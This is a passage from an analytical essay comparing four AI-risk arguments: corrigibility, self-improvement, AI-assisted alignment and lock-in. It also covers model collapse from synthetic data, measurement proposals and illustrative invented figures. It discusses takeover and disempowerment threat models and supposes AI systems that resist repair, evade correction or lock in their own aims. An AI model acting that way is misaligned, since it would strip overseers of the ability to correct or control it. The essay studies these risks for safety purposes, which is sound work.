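| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

When new data replace old, each model inherits all of the previous model's error and adds one more unit, so the gain is exactly one. If developers instead keep all the data, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total and adds a hundredth of a unit. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, stays below π²/6, or about 1.64. Larger batches alone do not bound the error, which still grows slowly in the middle column.

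Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. Each generation got worse when new data replaced the old, but error stayed level or fell when the old data was kept. With images of faces, error rose slowly even when all the data was kept, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor deterioration when they kept 10 per cent of the original data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that even with none of that data, the language models' error levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. They also found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse because the model had got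 worse, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had a limit.

Error can do harm even when it is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that models trained on all the accumulated data still do worse than models trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

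*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a more realistic mixture, in which every batch contains some fresh human data but nobody can tell it apart from AI output. In its simple statistical model, the estimates eventually converge on the truth if the human share stays above some fixed level above zero, however low. But convergence can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error of the estimated average takes about twice as much data. By the same mathematics, it takes 32 times as much if 90 per cent is synthetic, and about a quadrillion times as much if 99 per cent is. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that prevention takes more human data than earlier work had implied.

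The starting point can also affect whether a model declines. Turgeman and Tirer describe an earlier proof by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues that repeated retraining is stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data is large enough. This guarantees a basin of attraction around good performance, but it does not show that models must collapse when those conditions aren't met.

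Fresh evidence protects some feedback loops better than others. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, each example counts once, so human data can gradually correct the errors. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, people also take new measurements every round, but above the threshold their recycled confidence grows faster than the evidence. Old data are also easier to preserve than old opinions, because a company can store text from 2020 indefinitely, while the people who held opinions then may change their minds and will eventually die.

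### Telling a runaway from a decline that levels off

For beliefs, researchers need to measure how strongly chatbots influence people's opinions and how strongly those changed opinions influence the next chatbot. Most existing experiments measure only the first. A company could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes recent conversations, then randomly assign users to one or the other. Surveys outside the chatbot would show whether users' opinions had actually changed. If variety fell by less after each round of retraining, the decline would be levelling off; if it fell by more each time, that would suggest the loop was strengthening. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run smaller experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

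For institutions, statistics on labour's share of income go back more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues propose additional measures, such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) already looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, but distinguishes this disempowerment from the more permanent loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

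These all measure how far a decline has gone, not its gain. To estimate the gain, researchers could compare regions where AI displaced workers at different times for reasons unrelated to local politics. A runaway would require displacement to make governments less responsive to citizens, and that loss of influence to cause a larger round of displacement, not counting what cheaper AI would cause anyway. If governments instead protected workers more as displacement increased, the feedback would be negative. Wages alone could mislead, because in one scenario from Kulveit and colleagues they rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping point as an open question.

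Model collapse is the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers can already test each generation of models on human text that was never used in training, with separate scores for common and rare content. They know much less about how much AI output real training sets contain, because no method detects it reliably. Developers could keep a dated archive of human text from before chatbots, leave part of it out of training, and check whether each new model predicts the rarest passages as well as the previous one.

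## The four arguments compared

The feedback loops in the previous section could narrow a society's opinions or take power from people without anyone planning it, so they too could lead to lock-in. The table compares lock-in with the other three arguments.

| | Corrigibility | Self-improvement | AI-assisted alignment | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity that changes | An AI's distance from full corrigibility | AI's ability to do AI research | Share of an AI's important decisions that its developers would reject | Yearly chance that a regime or set of values ends |
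| Loop | The AI helps to repair its own faults | Better AI finds more improvements | Each generation helps to align the next | Power pays for ways to keep power, though lock-in can happen without a loop |
| Kind of threshold | Basin boundary | Gain threshold | Gain threshold for errors, which may depend on a good enough start | Point of no return |
| Opposing force | New faults from training and changed conditions | Harder discoveries, limited computing power | Bigger jumps in ability, faults that checks miss | Rivals, revolts, drifting values, decay |
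| Can people reverse a crossing? | Yes, while they can still retrain the AI | They can stop the acceleration, but the new abilities remain | Yes, until a generation can resist repair | No, by definition |
| Can they see it coming? | Partly, in weaker models, but there is no agreed measure | Yes, because they can estimate the gain while it is below one | Partly, for faults they know how to plant or detect | They can test only the components |

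The arguments differ in how much warning they allow. A self-improvement loop can give warning because it amplifies progress before its gain reaches one, as the Chicago pile amplified stray neutrons before it went critical. A corrigible AI near the edge of its basin may behave just like one at the centre. Lock-in may give no signal, because nothing has to grow for it to happen. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date that matters for planning is when people can no longer reduce the risk much. That may be years before AI takes over or economic growth visibly speeds up. For example, a government might settle who controls its automated army in a purchasing contract, long before anyone tries to misuse the army. People's influence may also fade gradually, with no single date to look for.

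Reversing a crossing can also leave some of its effects in place. A company could halt a self-improvement loop by taking away computers, as the safety rods halted the reaction in Fermi's pile. But much of the danger would remain, because the company's researchers would still know the new algorithms and the trained models would still exist.

### Errors the arguments invite

A feedback loop can exist without causing a runaway. Good overlooked this in his argument for an intelligence explosion. Concluding that alignment will keep improving because AI helps with alignment research is a hopeful version of the same mistake.

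People also mistake fast progress for a strong feedback loop. Human population growth is a good test case, because more people have more children and also make more of the inventions that keep people alive. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) fits curves to estimates of world population since 10,000 BCE. In these curves, the number of people added each year roughly quadruples around 1693, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. But the feedback hardly changes. Just before and just after that date, a population 1 per cent larger adds people about 1.6 per cent faster. The early population figures are rough, but the curves show how an outside input can multiply the speed of growth without strengthening the feedback. More money and computers could speed up AI research in the same way.

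A third error is to assume that a system that recovers well from small disturbances will also recover from large ones. Böttcher, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations*, give an example in which the opposite happens. Let r be a system's distance from its resting state, and let it change at the rate

dr/dt = μr − (1 + μ)r³ + 0.1r⁵

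When μ is −1, small disturbances fade quickly, and the system returns from any distance up to 1.8. When μ is −0.1, they fade a tenth as fast, but the system returns from any distance up to 3.0. The basin is widest, at almost 3.2, just before μ reaches zero and the resting state stops being stable. In the equation from the first section, slow recovery instead goes with a narrow basin, so recovery speed is not a reliable guide to basin width in general. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) gives an example of three systems that respond identically to tiny disturbances but differ greatly in how large a disturbance they can survive. So if a language model soon behaves well again after light training on bad data, its basin may be wide or narrow.

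Lock-in could be feasible without being likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that AI would make it feasible. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are right, a 30 per cent chance that some group then gains enough power to lock in its values, and a 40 per cent chance that such a group would choose to. The probability of deliberate lock-in is about 11 per cent. Proof that lock-in was feasible would raise it only to 12 per cent, so with these invented figures the important uncertainties are political.

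Finally, a loop that has started may not continue. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures and found that it reached infinity in 2026. By Yakovenko's analysis, population stayed close to a curve of this kind from about 1700 to 2000. But the percentage growth rate had already peaked in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change about 30 years late. Since 2000 population has grown more slowly than the curve, reaching 8.06 billion in 2023. Yakovenko expects population to peak in 2030, but this is another extrapolation, from a formula that automatically puts the peak in the year when the fitted curve would have reached infinity.

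### Accepting one claim without the others

Someone can expect AI research to accelerate without limit and still doubt that AI can align its successors. Carlsmith describes people who hold roughly this view and think AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for alignment until human researchers have made radical progress. These beliefs are consistent because a computer can check whether a program runs faster but not whether a safety case is sound. Someone can also expect AI to align its successors but not to accelerate research without limit. If research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, self-improvement will not sustain itself, and people will have more time to check each new model.

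Corrigibility and AI-assisted alignment are more closely related, but neither guarantees the other. A fully corrigible AI could still be a poor alignment researcher. People could get sound research from an AI that is not corrigible, if they can check its work thoroughly and keep it contained.

The arguments for lock-in and AI-assisted alignment both assume that AI can carry the same aims forward without distorting them. Anyone who expects each generation of AI to distort its aims has some reason to doubt that AI could enforce a dictator's constitution for a million years. But the dictator's task is easier, because a dominant state can ban more capable AI, which avoids the jumps in capability that cause most new errors, and can keep resetting its systems to an earlier copy. A pessimist about alignment might also expect AI systems to lock in aims of their own. Doubts about alignment therefore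 affect whose values seem likely to last more than they affect whether any values seem likely to last.

### How success or failure spreads

The claims are logically separate, but the outcome of one affects the prospects of the others. A chain of AI systems that align their successors needs something like the corrigibility basin, because each system has to want its successor's faults removed. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a stage at which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage other risks and make strategic decisions. Corrigibility would not be enough at that stage, because an AI that accepted every correction could still cause a catastrophe through bad judgement. Redwood Research therefore hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation makes the next wiser and more competent as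 well as better aligned. People could cover some weaknesses at first, for instance by making the strategic decisions themselves. The group is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach.

A less ambitious chain could start with an AI that does not look for its own faults but answers truthfully when people ask about any it has noticed. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes this case and points out that it leaves more of the work to people. They have to know what to ask, understand the answers and design the repairs, all of which takes time.

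Fast self-improvement takes that time away. Ord expects it to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and public understanding. Each new model would also be a bigger advance on the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

The invented figures from the section on AI-assisted alignment show how this could turn a chain around. Three months of progress multiply an AI's error by 1.6, and each month of checking removes a fifth of the error that remains. If progress becomes s times as fast and checking stays the same, a generation that takes three months multiplies the error by

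k = 1.6^s × 0.8³

The first generation starts with an error of 10 per cent, and self-improvement then speeds up progress a little each quarter.

| Quarter | Speed of progress, s | k | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 7.3% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.09 | 7.9% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.19 | 9.4% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.31 | 12.4% |

For nine months each model is better aligned than the one before, and the developers have good reason to think their method works. The error starts to rise once progress exceeds 1.42 times its original speed, even though the method has not changed. If progress had not sped up, the error would have fallen to 3 per cent by the end of the sixth quarter.

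Releasing models more often would not help by itself. If the developers replaced the last generation with two that took six weeks each, both jumps would be smaller, but each model would get half as much checking. The error would still rise by 31 per cent over the quarter. To keep the error from rising at that pace of progress, the developers would have to make checking 40 per cent faster or spend about 4.2 months checking every three months' worth of progress. With the second option, they would lose five weeks of their lead over rivals each time.

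Redwood Research calls this extra effort a "deference-goodness tax" and thinks it could range from negligible to ten times the effort that goes into capabilities. It expects the tax to fall as AI labour becomes plentiful, because it thinks this work depends more on thought, and less on computing power, than capability research does. If the first AI systems are good enough, Redwood Research tentatively estimates a more than 90 per cent chance that they could manage the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though this is a guess about systems nobody has built. In the example, a month would not cover even one quarter at double speed, but no lead would be needed if checking became 40 per cent faster.

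Lock-in would preserve whatever alignment the chain had reached. An institution that froze its AI after the third quarter would keep an error of 7.3 per cent, and one that waited until the sixth would keep 12.4 per cent. At the original speed, waiting would have been better. The best time to stop therefore depends on whether the chain is still converging, which the developers may not know.

Lock-in could also happen before anyone has aligned a superintelligence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, already compares many hard-to-reverse challenges by when they arise and when the chance to deal with them ends. It argues that people can't solve only alignment and leave everything else to an aligned superintelligence, because a small group could first seize a country with AI of intermediate ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect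 this risk to come earlier than an AI takeover, since the AI would be working with people who already had some power. Any superintelligence built later would belong to that group, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities to prevent this end even sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign, so this opportunity could end as soon as the winner is clear, while both governments still look independent.

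### Which tests are possible, and which happen only once

Self-improvement is the easiest of the four claims to test, because laboratories can estimate the gain repeatedly while it is below one. They can also run a reversal test, holding computing power fixed for a while to see whether progress slows. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long each cycle of improvement takes, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Those figures would also help show how much time is available to check each successor. A long acceleration with no growth in outside inputs would be decisive evidence, but the test would be dangerous because it would produce a series of ever more capable AI systems.

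For corrigibility, researchers can push many copies of a small model away from good behaviour and see which return. Böttcher and colleagues estimate the size of a basin similarly, by starting a simulated system from many random states and counting the share that reach the resting state. But random disturbances would probably miss any directions in which a model's basin is narrow. If one disturbance in 10,000 is dangerous, a test of 1,000 random disturbances has a 90 per cent chance of finding no dangerous ones. Researchers should therefore also test the disturbances that real training produces, and have a separate team search for harmful ones.

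To test AI-assisted alignment, researchers can follow many chains of successors, some with a worse start than others, as long as people could still overpower the strongest model if it turned out to be misaligned. Past that point, they enter what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them not to. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* links the first critical try to the point when AI systems could first kill or disempower everyone if they tried. If alignment fails then, there may be no one able to run another test.

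More tests on weaker systems cannot remove this risk. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the powerful systems differ from the tested ones in some way that matters, and that alignment fails half the time if they do. The risk of failure is then at least 10 per cent, however many tests the weaker models pass. To reduce it, researchers need reasons to think the two kinds of system are alike, from a better theory of how training generalises or from examining the networks' internals. The corrigibility argument has the same limit, because the systems whose corrigibility matters most are those that could stop people from repairing them.

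For lock-in, researchers cannot run even a small version of the decisive test. They can test whether AI preserves a charter, whether its values drift and whether attackers can break its security. But to test whether people could reverse lock-in, they would first have to create a world that may be locked in. If people managed to change it back, it was not locked in, and if they failed, the experiment would have caused the harm it was meant to study. A trial institution has to be one that people can shut down, so it cannot show whether a dominant institution could prevent them from doing so.
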